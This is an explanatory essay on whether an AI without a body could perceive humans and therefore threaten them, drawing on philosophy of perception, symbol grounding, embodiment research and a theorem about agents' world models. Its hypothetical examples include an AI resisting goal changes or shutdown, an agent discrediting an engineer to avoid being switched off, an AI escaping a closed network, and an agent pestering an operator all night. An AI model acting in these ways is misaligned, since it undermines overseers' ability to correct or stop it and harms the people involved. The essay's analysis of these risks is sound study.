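# Whether an AI without a body could perceive humans and therefore be a threat to them

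## The argument that a bodiless AI could not perceive people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots are software running on computers, mostly in data centres, and have no bodies. People have long disagreed about whether more capable systems could endanger humans or even cause their extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scenarios in this dispute into two groups. In the first, the danger comes from accidents or misuse, as when somebody uses an AI system to design a pathogen. In the second, which the paper describes as more prominent in the literature, a system pursues goals that clash with human interests and resists when people try to change those goals or shut it down.

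Sceptics have many replies to the scenario of clashing goals, and one of them starts from the missing body. People find one another by looking, listening and touching. A program has no eyes or skin, and all that reaches it is data. On this view a human being would not stand out from the rest of the data as a separate thing, and a system that cannot pick humans out cannot set itself against them. Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

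1. The AI has no body and no human-like senses.
2. Without a body and human-like senses, it cannot single out humans as distinct things.
3. It cannot target what it cannot single out.
4. What it cannot target, it does not threaten.

Conclusion: the AI is not a threat to humans.

The argument is valid, since each premise begins where the previous one ends. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which premise is false. Refuting a premise removes this reason to think AI is not a threat, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. A system might perceive people well and still be harmless because it is weak, is closely supervised, or has decent goals.

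The word "cannot" makes premises 2 and 3 very strong claims. A single bodiless system that singles out humans would refute premise 2 as worded. A defender could weaken "cannot" to "probably does not", but that would also weaken the conclusion. Suppose someone is certain of premise 1 and gives each of the other three a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and the argument supports the conclusion only to that degree. There is a 27% chance that at least one premise is false, in which case the argument doesn't establish whether the conclusion is true.

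### A version that starts from the self

The forum post *Ontological Reasons to be Optimistic About AI* reaches nearly the same conclusion by a different argument. Its writer is a former solipsist, who once believed that nothing exists except the mind. The post claims that an AI will very probably never have a self, and that without one it cannot single out humanity as an "enemy".

On this account, a self has to tell itself apart from its surroundings, so it must already assume that surroundings exist. In humans, the senses help make this distinction. The brain uses sight, touch and the other senses to build a map of which hands and feet belong to it. In some disorders the map fails, and people feel that a limb is something foreign attached to them. But the writer does not think the senses are enough, because something also has to observe. The writer describes a period of seeming to have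 two minds, one that acted and one that watched.

The writer then goes through the parts of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI: inputs, outputs, a loss function (a score for how wrong an output was) and backpropagation (a procedure that works out how to adjust the network's connections to lower that score). The writer classes all of these as "sensory" and finds no part that stands back and watches. On this view, the AI is always working and has no existence apart from its work, whereas a human mind can be independent of its surroundings. The writer argues that because sensory organs cannot produce a mind of that sort, the AI will never have the self it would need to be a threat.

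The post's argument differs slightly from the four-premise one. The writer accepts that the AI has senses of a kind but denies that it has an observer, so the argument does not depend on premise 1. In place of premises 1 and 2, the writer argues that without an observer there is no line between self and surroundings, and therefore nothing outside the AI for it to oppose. The label "sensory" is a poor fit, because only the inputs resemble a sense. The loss function and backpropagation belong to training, and most systems run without them once people are using them.

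The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the post doesn't explain why a system would need a self before it could aim at something else. The writer's closing example also counts against this step. Most animals fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection, and the writer asks why anyone would expect an AI to do better. Yet many animals that fail the test hunt particular other animals. The post also describes these animals as having a sense of self even though they fail, which leaves it unclear what failing the test is supposed to prove. The strength of the claim also changes, from "highly unlikely" at the start, to a flat inability, to a final concession that an AI might manage it with immense time and resources.

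The essayist Venkatesh Rao has made a fuller case, one that leans on the body itself.

### Where the surveys put the "no body" objection

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" as one of thirteen technical objections to AI risk. He calls the argument common and replies in two sentences that an AI with internet access can affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices, computer-run infrastructure or even DNA synthesis.

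That answer concerns how an AI could act, so it fits an objection Kyle Munkittrick raised in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*: "I can't see how AGI gets hands" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person). Munkittrick accepted for the sake of argument that a very capable AI might go rogue overnight, but he argued that it would be trapped if it were on a closed computer network. If it escaped and spread to other machines, it might wreck communications, but it would still need people or robots to do its "dirty work". He thought it absurd that it could trick enough people into turning a whole economy over to it.

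The AI Munkittrick describes knows that humans exist but cannot reach them. The AI in the perception argument might control every factory on Earth and still be harmless, because nothing in its view of the world would correspond to a person. One objection can therefore fail while the other holds. Yampolskiy's list of channels may well satisfy someone who shares Munkittrick's doubt, but it does not weaken premise 2. A defender of premise 2 could even object that hiring help requires finding a person and giving that person instructions, which the AI supposedly cannot do. Infrastructure is different, since a program can send commands to a power station without any notion of who depends on it.

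Yampolskiy has a separate entry, also in the technical group, for "AI Can't be Conscious". The argument that an AI could not perceive people starts from the entry about bodies and gets much of its appeal from the entry about consciousness, but none of his headings covers it.

Other overviews give the argument no more room. Swoboda and colleagues picked out the three arguments against existential risk that they judged most popular: one that the topic distracts from present harms, one from human frailty, and one about checkpoints at which people could intervene. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) grouped sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake they thought the sceptic was making. One group, "Something is Impossible Illusion", covers claims that some development can never happen. Premise 2 is such a claim, though whether it is mistaken depends on the evidence. The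 forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, has an *AI Risk Skepticism* tag page with more than thirty posts. Their titles cover topics such as deception and analogies to evolution, and none mentions bodies or perception.

The argument has been neglected, but it could still be right. Few people have tried to state it carefully, so its terms need clear definitions.

### What a current system takes in and puts out

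A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Software splits the text into short pieces, often whole words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The model uses these numbers to produce the next piece, then repeats the process until the reply is complete. A multimodal model also accepts images, video or sound. Typically the software cuts a picture into small patches, or a recording into short slices, and converts these into numbers too, so the same input can include both a photograph and a sentence.

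An AI agent is such a model in a loop with other software. For example, the input to an agent that chases a company's unpaid invoices might include an instruction from the company, a spreadsheet, a scanned letter, a voicemail and a folder of old emails. Its output is text, but some of that text is computer code or a command, such as one to search the mailbox or send a message. The other software carries out the command and adds the result to the input. The model reads the result and writes the next command, and the loop continues until the job is done or somebody stops it.

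Premise 1 therefore combines two claims, that the agent has no body and that it has nothing like human senses. The first is true, but the second is harder to judge. A photograph records much of the light that would reach an eye, and a voicemail records much of the sound that would reach an ear. However, the agent cannot walk around a photographed object to see its other side, it has no touch or smell, and it receives only what someone gives it or what its own commands fetch.

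### Terms

*Embodiment* here means having a physical body through which a system senses, acts and has something of its own to maintain. An animal meets every part of this definition. A server in a data centre is a physical object that needs power and cooling, but the invoice agent does not use it to explore the world, and someone else ordinarily keeps it running. A robot senses and acts through a body, but whether it has anything of its own to maintain is debatable.

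*Perception*, in the functional sense, is taking in information about a thing and using it to guide behaviour, whether or not anything is felt. *Experience* is the feeling itself, such as what it is like to see a face or touch a hand.

"Singling out" covers three tasks of different difficulty. *Detection* is registering that something is there, *recognition* is classing it as a human, and *identification* is telling which human it is. A porch light with a motion sensor detects a visitor, but it would also switch on for a large dog. For the invoice agent, detection would mean registering that something answers at a certain email address, recognition would mean working out that the answer came from a person and was not an automatic reply, and identification would mean working out that the person is the accounts manager who promised payment in March. Blackmail requires identifying a particular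 victim, while an attack on people in general requires only recognition.

LessWrong's reference page *Ontology* offers a helpful way to describe the middle task. An agent's ontology is the way it groups things into categories. Two English speakers, Alice and Bob, would sort nearly the same objects under "chair", which is why they can talk about chairs and predict each other. In these terms, Premise 2 is the claim that a bodiless AI's ontology would have no category that matches "human". According to the page, AI systems might well group things very differently from people, and this is a source of danger because a system that lacks human concepts may behave in surprising ways. The perception argument starts from a similar possibility but concludes that the AI would not be a threat.

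A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. A system need not feel desire to have a goal in this sense; a chess program has the goal of checkmate. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. Staying switched on is a standard example of an instrumental goal, since a system can do little to achieve its other goals once it is switched off.

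That distinction matters for *targeted harm*, in which affecting a person is the system's aim or a means to its aim. An agent that discredits an engineer so that the engineer cannot shut it down has targeted the engineer, even if it is not hostile to engineers. The forum post's word "enemy" is therefore too narrow. *Untargeted harm* is a side effect of pursuing something else. Munkittrick quotes an example from the writer Michael Anissimov, in which AI systems remove or alter the atmosphere for their own purposes and everyone dies. Premise 4 has to exclude cases like this one.

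### Two meanings of "perceive"

Premise 2 is most persuasive when "single out" refers to experience, since a program without a body arguably has no felt encounter with anybody. Premise 3 is most persuasive when "single out" refers to information, since it is hard to see how a system could aim at something it has no information about.

Read that way, the premises "the AI does not experience people" and "the AI cannot target what it has no information about" don't establish whether the AI can target people. Philosophers call this equivocation, where an argument seems valid only because a word changes meaning partway through.

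A defender can use "single out" in one sense throughout, but either choice leaves a premise that needs support. If it means experience, premise 3 becomes the claim that a system cannot target what it does not experience, which needs an argument. Yampolskiy rejects the related claim that only a conscious AI could be dangerous. He writes that the case for AI risk does not depend on AI systems having qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He gives little argument for this, but his position shows that a defender can't take premise 3 for granted. If "single out" means information, premise 2 becomes the claim that a system without a body cannot obtain or use information that separates humans from everything else. That is a factual claim, which experiments can help test.

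A defender's most interesting option is probably to connect the two readings. Perhaps a system without embodied experience has no real information about people, only patterns among symbols that people find meaningful. This is a question of grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it is about. If such a system does lack this information, premise 2 on the experience reading would imply premise 2 on the information reading, and the conclusion would again follow from the premises.

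### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 can be checked for a given system by looking at what input it receives and what it runs on. The premise is true of a text-only chatbot but not of a robot.

The relevant evidence for premise 2 depends on how "perceive" is read. On the experience reading, the question is one for philosophy, because no experiment now available settles whether an AI experiences anything. On the information reading, researchers can give AI models photographs, films of people moving, or written text, and measure how well the models detect, recognise and identify humans. Biology and engineering could also show that human-like senses are unnecessary, if animals or devices find people through senses quite unlike human sight and hearing. Animals still have bodies, though, so they cannot show that a body is unnecessary.

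A model's failure on such a test is evidence only about that model, but premise 2 covers every bodiless system, so a single pass counts directly against it. A defender may fairly object that people wrote the text and took the photographs, so the model may be borrowing human senses second-hand. Whether borrowed senses count as "human-like senses" in premise 1 is partly a question of wording. If they do, the argument survives but no longer applies to the systems that companies build.

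Assessing premise 3 requires a theory of what an agent must be able to represent to reach its goals, and experiments in which a model could act against a particular person it knows only from documents. Premise 4 depends on whether serious harm requires a target. Incidents with deployed systems are relevant to premises 2, 3 and 4, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because it is usually clearer from the record what a system did than what its behaviour was aimed at.

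## Philosophical arguments that perceiving others requires a body

Defenders of Premise 2 have to explain why learning from enormous quantities of text and pictures, much of it by and about people, would not give an AI model any notion of a person. Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* offers one detailed explanation. Defenders can find others in the philosophy of language and in research on how the brain responds to seeing other people move.

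### Rao's argument from experience

Rao wrote his essay when the text model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 were current. He accepts that drones can kill people, that a bad software update could cause pile-ups among self-driving cars, and that trading programs could lose billions. He regards these as ordinary engineering risks, but rejects the fear of a superintelligent machine with intentions of its own.

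Such a fear makes sense, Rao argues, only if there is something it is like to be the machine. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Rao is open to a computer having experience in this sense. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons little by little with circuits that do the same work, and he can find no good reason why the salamander's experience would have to vanish along the way (or why it couldn't). His objection concerns the material from which current models learn. It runs roughly as follows:

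1. A creature's experience hangs together because the creature encounters a world, and the world hangs together.
2. Two things help such experience to develop. One is *situatedness*, which means occupying a particular place, with a boundary between oneself and everything else. The other is embodiment, which for Rao means consisting of matter that one cares about and tries to protect or perpetuate.
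3. A child in this position gradually sorts its perceptions into "I" and "not-I", forms maps of both, and comes to recognise other minds in the "not-I".
4. Internet data is not "worldlike". It isn't about anything in the way that an infant's visual field is about the infant's surroundings.
5. A model trained on internet data therefore cannot make this division, and so never gets as far as other minds.

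Rao uses distance to show what "worldlike" means. People can touch nearby things but can only look at things farther off, though the view changes in a regular way as they walk. Distant mountains look almost flat, and the night sky looks completely flat. All of this centres on the body, so a child can work out where the body ends. A copy of the internet has no such centre. For example, a photograph of a kitchen may sit next to a paragraph of tax law. Rao thinks a model trained on this could at best have something like a dream. It might get a sense of time from the order of the data, but no sense of space, matter or a body.

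Step 4 is the weakest. In the same passage, Rao describes the internet as a junk-heap of recorded sensations from the world and text that people have produced about it. But a recorded sensation of the world is about the world, and each piece carries information about people even if the heap has no order. Light from a particular face made the photograph of that face, and a story about a woman missing her train probably came from somebody who knows what women and trains are.

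There is some reason to doubt one reply Rao could make, that the heap is too jumbled for a model to learn from. Suppose a model is learning to predict the next words of a story in which Anna hides a key while Ben is out of the room. What Ben does when he returns depends on what he saw, which is different from what Anna knows. A model that distinguishes Anna from Ben will make better predictions than one that confuses them, and training strengthens whatever improves the predictions. Training may not always teach a model this distinction, but it doesn't require the model to find the edge of its own body first.

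The internet also carries live data from webcams, satellites, seismographs and phones. An agent that can turn a camera and receive the new image has part of what Rao wants from a body, because its actions predictably change what it receives. It would still have nothing of its own to protect, and access to many cameras wouldn't give it a single point of view. This reply therefore meets only part of the requirement for situatedness and doesn't provide any of what Rao calls embodiment.

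Rao doesn't say that a body is necessary. He calls situatedness and embodiment "partially sufficient" conditions for experience and describes being like a robot as one route to it among others. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero has no body or sensors and deals only with the board. If such a program can have something resembling an "I" and a "not-I", Rao's account doesn't support the "cannot" in premise 2, only a narrower claim about models that learn from the internet.

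He also stops short of concluding that these models pose no special threat. He says that a system with a dreamlike picture of reality might pose one, and compares it to a person in psychosis who attacks a stranger with a brick, but that nothing about this would be "super".

Near the end of the essay, Rao suggests that training an AI in a robot body could give it coherent experience. Aligning it with human wishes might then be a genuine problem, though he thinks this is about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asks why Rao thinks it so unlikely, in a LessWrong comment that another reader copied below the essay. Byrnes considers and rejects three possible reasons: that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it won't want to crush humanity, and that it won't be able to. He answers the first by saying that "never" is a very long time. If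 powerful AI needs a body, people can give it one. This reply doesn't dispute premise 2, but it means that an AI's lack of a body would reassure people only until somebody gave it one.

### Symbol grounding

The symbol grounding problem is an older and more careful form of the idea that a model's data isn't about anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols that a machine handles only by their shapes could get their meaning from anything except more meaningless symbols. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. In the same way, a language model might link "person" to "walks", "speaks" and "dies", and link each of those to further words, without ever connecting any of them to an actual person. The problem remains a standard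 objection to text-only systems, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats text as ungrounded, like other symbols.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's own solution, which starts from the senses. A creature first forms *iconic* representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto its sensory surfaces. These let it judge how similar two inputs are. It then reduces the iconic representations to *categorical* ones, which let it identify what kind of thing it is facing. A basic set of words attaches to these categories, and the learner can build all other words by combining the basic ones. For example, someone who has grounded "woman", "husband" and "dead" can learn "widow" from a definition without having met one.

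These steps require a sensory surface, which a camera has, but not obviously a body that moves, feels hunger or looks after itself. Harnad's problem is therefore serious for a model that has only ever received text, and less serious for a multimodal model that learns from captioned pictures, though it is unclear how much less. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* describes multimodal models as a potential solution, but cautions that researchers don't yet know how far the models integrate words with images. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, is more doubtful. He thinks current models, including multimodal ones, probably lack true grounding. He points out that developers usually begin with a language model and then try to add grounding, whereas animals begin with grounding and a few species, including humans, build language on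 top. In a footnote, he adds that grounding may be necessary for experience but not for thought or understanding.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière raise a different difficulty in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Linking a word to a sensory representation only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the sensory representation about the world. If they are right, having senses isn't enough to explain how even human words come to be about the world. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises their two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The causal connection can be indirect, so a body isn't required. Training could plausibly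 count as the history of selection, because it keeps the internal states that help a model predict and discards those that don't.

### Whether a language model's words refer

A related dispute is about *reference*, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. If a model's words for people do not refer to people, a defender of premise 2 could say that the model only appears to know about humans.

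The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen (2023) object, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, that a language model's words may refer to people even though the model has never met anybody. They imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a friend, Luke, texts the same words. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. The text in a model's training data has the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer too.

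Mandelkern and Linzen's closing example is closer to the AI in the perception argument. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He eventually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that he is talking about real things. But Izzy has a human brain, and Mandelkern and Linzen assume he means what he writes. They leave open whether a language model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, and whether it can have even a modest, unspoken intention to use words as others use them.

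Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's words have no meaning. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing settles what its word "bat" means. They also argue that borrowing a word's meaning from other speakers takes an intention, and quote an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has not borrowed the emperor's name, because he does not intend to refer to the emperor.

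The outcome of this dispute matters less to premise 2 than one might expect. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Luke refers to Peano even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, so a word can refer to a person even when its user can't single that person out. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right instead, it is still true, as they accept, that people gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by reading what models produce. It is hard to see how a chatbot could reliably lead people to the truth about whether any mammals can fly unless something in the system matched the facts about bats. A thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature even though the thermometer has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a text-trained model has information about the things that words stand for, but by "information" they seem to mean something like concepts or beliefs, which is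 more than functional perception requires.

They also see a problem with identifying people by name. Millions of people share the name Muhammad, but a model has a single *vector*, or list of numbers, for it. They suggest that if a famous boxer dominates the training data, the name might refer to the boxer even when the model is telling a different Muhammad his credit score. But that vector is only a starting point, which the model adjusts based on the surrounding words. Rhee, a physicist, stresses this dependence on context and notes that language models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A model could use an address and account number to tell one Muhammad from another, as a bank clerk does.

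Rhee himself takes a middle position. He denies that language models perceive, understand or refer as humans do. But people's dealings with the world shape their language, and training on that language turns its patterns into numerical relations that affect what the model produces. He concludes that models may have a second-hand kind of reference. Such reference casts doubt on premise 2 under the information reading, since second-hand information about people can still guide what a system does.

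### Recognising other people through one's own body

A defender can also appeal to how humans recognise one another. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that people perceive through their bodies and understand other people's gestures the same way. On this view, someone who watches a person reach for a cup recognises the movement from their own experience of making it, rather than seeing an object move and deducing that it is thirsty.

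*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio co-wrote, describes brain regions that are active both when people perform an action and when they see or hear somebody else perform a similar one. The observer's brain may be matching the other person's movement to its own instructions for making that movement, which may help the observer work out what the other person intends. According to the paper, people's expertise in their own bodies also lets them read actions and intentions from a point-light display, a film that reduces a moving person to a few dots.

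This is probably the best support for premise 2. If recognising people means matching them to one's own body, a system without a body has nothing to match them to.

But the evidence concerns how humans perceive others. Kadambi and colleagues write only that the shared brain regions "may" support the understanding of others, and activity in a region during a task doesn't prove that the task depends on it. Even if humans did depend on these regions, a machine might do the same job by another method, just as a calculator doesn't add the way children do when they count on their fingers. A model that has processed millions of pictures of people could learn which shapes and movements belong to them by comparing the pictures with one another. Kadambi and colleagues report that newer models, which also had no bodies, recognised a figure in dots that an older one had taken for a constellation, although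 they still failed when the figure was tilted by 20 degrees. The researchers expect more training and better designs to bring further improvement.

They don't expect training to supply bodily experience. A model can process the words "heat" and "hunger" without ever having felt warm or needed food. This gap is real on almost any view, but it is specifically a gap in experience.

### Why some researchers think a missing body makes AI less safe

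Kadambi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of embodiment that are usually treated as one. *External embodiment* is interaction with the outside world, such as seeing a saltshaker, planning how to reach it and picking it up. *Internal embodiment* is the continuous tracking of one's own internal state. In an animal, this means sensing hunger, temperature or fatigue and keeping each within safe limits. Research on embodied AI has concentrated on the external kind. A robot arm that passes the salt has external embodiment, but it may have no internal state that it regulates.

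Cameras, microphones and robot arms can give a system external embodiment, the kind most plainly connected with finding people. A system without internal embodiment would lack needs. The perception argument has a gap here, because it isn't obvious why lacking needs would stop a system from noticing a human standing in front of it. Internal embodiment may not even require a body in the ordinary sense. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, a press release about the version of the paper in the journal Neuron, the internal signals could track things like uncertainty, confidence and processing load. A program in a data centre could have such signals.

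Kadambi and colleagues also draw the opposite lesson about danger, arguing that an AI which models internal states might be less likely to behave in ways that look sociopathic or harmfully indifferent to others. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior researchers, told UCLA Health that the lack of internal costs is a safety limitation because it leaves a system with no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident mistakes or resist manipulation. Josh Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, told FARSIGHT, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, that "without embodiment, AI is unsafe". He thinks a machine learns about cause and effect by acting physically on the world and meeting resistance, and that one with no "skin in the game" will reach wrong conclusions.

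Bongard and Rao therefore begin from nearly the same observation, that current AI has nothing of its own at stake, but draw very different conclusions. Rao thinks an AI would need a stake before it could have the frightening kind of agency, while Bongard thinks having a stake would teach it caution. Neither has direct evidence on whether bodiless systems do more or less harm than comparable systems with bodies. Much of the reasoning is by analogy with humans, and many people who are keenly aware of their own fragility are careless with other people's, which weakens Bongard's argument. A machine that tries to preserve itself might also resist being switched off.

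Kadambi and colleagues mention work with simulated learning agents in which helpful behaviour appeared only when the agents' internal states were coupled, so that one agent's condition affected the other's. Having needs wasn't enough to make an agent helpful. If the result carries over to larger systems, a body would make an AI safer only if the AI's wellbeing were tied to that of the people around it.

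The worry that Iacoboni and Bongard share mostly affects premise 4 of the perception argument, because a system that makes confident mistakes can hurt people it never aimed at. Bongard's remark about cause and effect does concern information, but even if he is right, poor causal understanding would make an AI worse at dealing with people and would not stop it from detecting them.

### If only experience is missing

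None of these arguments shows that a system without a body can't take in and use information about people. Harnad's argument comes closest to showing this, for models that have only ever received text. We can then suppose that a bodiless AI can collect and use such information, and lacks only a felt sense of people.

Premise 2 would be true on the experience reading. The AI wouldn't know what it is like to feel pain or be looked at, which might make it a poor judge of some human reactions, but it could still match a voice to a name. Kadambi accepts a similar possibility in The Debrief's *The Body Gap*, where she says an AI could be highly intelligent and still lack the embodied grounding that characterises human understanding.

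Premise 3 would then also have to be true when "perceive" means "experience", and in that sense it looks false. A heat-seeking missile presumably experiences nothing, yet it steers towards an aircraft engine because its sensor responds to heat and its fins respond to the sensor. Rao's own list of ordinary risks includes drones that kill.

VanRullen treats intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as separate from consciousness, and argues that existential risk rises with intelligence. If somebody could add consciousness to a current AI without changing its abilities, he says, its intelligence would be just as limited as before, and it is hard to see why that would cause a catastrophe. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines examining a program and predicting that it will destroy humanity. Russell says that learning the program is conscious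 would not change the prediction. By the same reasoning, learning that it is not conscious shouldn't change the prediction either.

The defender could also argue that some of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, such as forming concepts or reasoning flexibly, might be impossible without consciousness. VanRullen takes this possibility seriously and calls it "conscious supremacy". If it is true, an AI without experience would stay too limited to be an existential threat. But he thinks companies racing to build more capable systems would then end up building conscious ones, deliberately or by accident, which is similar to Byrnes's answer about robot bodies. The idea would also help premise 2 only if picking out a human being requires consciousness, and the fact that a missile can pick out an engine suggests that it may not.

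## What theory says about goals, world models and harm without a target

A heat-seeking missile steers by reacting to heat moment by moment. The AI systems in the more worrying scenarios have a harder task, which is to pursue a goal through many steps while people help, interrupt or get in the way. If that requires information about the effects people have, then an AI that fits premise 2 will be bad at the tasks that make an AI dangerous. Researchers have argued for decades over whether it does, and part of the dispute now has a mathematical answer.

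### Brooks's case against world models

A *world model* is information in a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that the world is its own best model. For example, a robot that turns away from anything its sensors find close by can cross a crowded room without a map and without predicting where anyone will walk, because it can always take another reading.

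Brooks's position was milder than the slogan. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, a retrospective on his paper, quotes his later complaint that critics had wrongly taken him to reject all representation. He objected to the kind used in traditional AI, "an objective model of the world with individuated entities, tracked and identified over time". Premise 3 requires something similar, because it says a system must single people out before it can target them. If Brooks was right, a machine can deal effectively with the things around it without singling them out. Someone who cites him to defend premise 2, because he thought bodies were important, will therefore find premise 3 harder to defend.

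Brooks wanted AI research to build on mobile robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research, and proposes operating systems and databases as other real environments for agents. The mathematics of agents is the same whether an observation comes from an eye or a mailbox. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses "embodiment" broadly, to mean whatever observations an agent can receive and whatever actions it can take, so new software tools change an agent's embodiment just as new sensors do. Results in this field therefore apply to systems without bodies, but they can't show that a source such as a mailbox supplies enough information.

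### A theorem about general agents

People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to support the idea that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem is only a *policy*, the rule by which an agent turns its history and its goal into the next action. The policy could take the same action in every situation, so it need not represent what it controls. Richens and colleagues aim for a stronger result in their own theorem.

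In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. When it takes an action, each possible next state has a fixed probability that depends on the current state and the action. A complete list of these probabilities would let someone simulate the environment, so a world model here is an approximation of that list.

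The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either at once or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better option depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard the engineer is to find, so a robot that reliably picks it must have some accurate information about both.

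The *failure rate*, δ (delta), measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the highest possible chance. For example, it must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time. The theorem does not depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

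### Reading an agent's expectations from its choices

Suppose an agent runs a packaging line. Whenever the machine stops, the agent can sound a buzzer, and there is a probability P = 0.2 that an operator then restarts the machine. To find out what the agent's policy contains about P, an examiner can give it an either-or goal:

- switch on the green lamp first, and then get at most k restarts from the next 50 uses of the buzzer; or
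- switch on the red lamp first, and then get more than k restarts from the next 50 uses.

The agent can't influence how many restarts it gets. It can only choose which outcome to bet on, and the lamp's colour shows its choice. When k is 2, red is far safer, because about ten restarts are likely. When k is 30, green is almost certain to succeed. The examiner tries every k from 0 to 50 and notes where the agent changes lamps. A perfect agent changes at the median number of restarts, which is 10. Dividing 10 by 50 gives 0.2, the operator's actual rate.

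An imperfect agent has only a little room to change lamps at the wrong value of k. When k is 9, green has a 44% chance of success and red has a 56% chance. Green is then only about 80% as good as red, so an agent with δ = 0.1 can't choose it. When k is 10, green has a 58% chance and red has a 42% chance, so the agent has to choose green. The imperfect agent's choices therefore also give exactly 0.2 in this example.

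An exact answer is partly luck. What Richens and colleagues prove is that the estimate will be wrong by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each use of the buzzer involves two sub-goals (sounding it at the stopped machine, then the outcome) and the lamp adds one more, so 50 uses make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.19 at depth 11, 0.06 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1001. The estimate could therefore lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.39 at depth 11, which is nearly useless, but must lie between 0.18 and 0.22 at depth 1001. With δ = 0.9, an agent may do only a tenth as well as the best possible one, yet the largest error at depth 1001 is still only about 0.06, so even this agent has to encode a good deal of information if it can handle goals that long.

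Richens and colleagues also tried the method on small learning agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem's assumptions may therefore be stricter than necessary, though the test environment was far simpler than a factory.

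### What the agent encodes about the operator

The packaging agent's policy contains a fairly accurate figure for what the operator does, but it need not contain anything that corresponds to a human being. If an automatic reset switch with the same 20% success rate replaced the operator, the agent could behave exactly as before. A defender of premise 2 can therefore fairly say that this agent hasn't singled anyone out.

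The agent can still act on the operator. Suppose it could also text the operator, and this got it restarted 60% of the time. An agent with long-term goals would switch to texting, and it might send messages all night. It would then be affecting a person as a means to its aim, which fits the definition of targeting, even though it had not classed that person as human. This looks like a counterexample to premise 3. A defender of the argument could reply that the agent aims only at restarts and that the operator's lost sleep is a side effect, but then the case becomes a counterexample to premise 4.

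How much more the agent must encode depends on its goals and surroundings. Zhu calls an internal representation *control-sufficient* if an agent using it can do as well as one using the entire history of its observations and actions. Such a representation can leave out any difference that doesn't affect the best choice, including the difference between an operator and a reset switch in this example. But suppose the operator goes home at six, ignores the buzzer after several false alarms, answers polite messages sooner and can switch the agent off. A reset switch does none of these things, so an agent that treats the two alike will do worse. The more ways people affect whether an agent achieves its goals, the more closely one of its categories probably has to match "human". This is a plausible argument about what helps an agent succeed, but no theorem here proves it.

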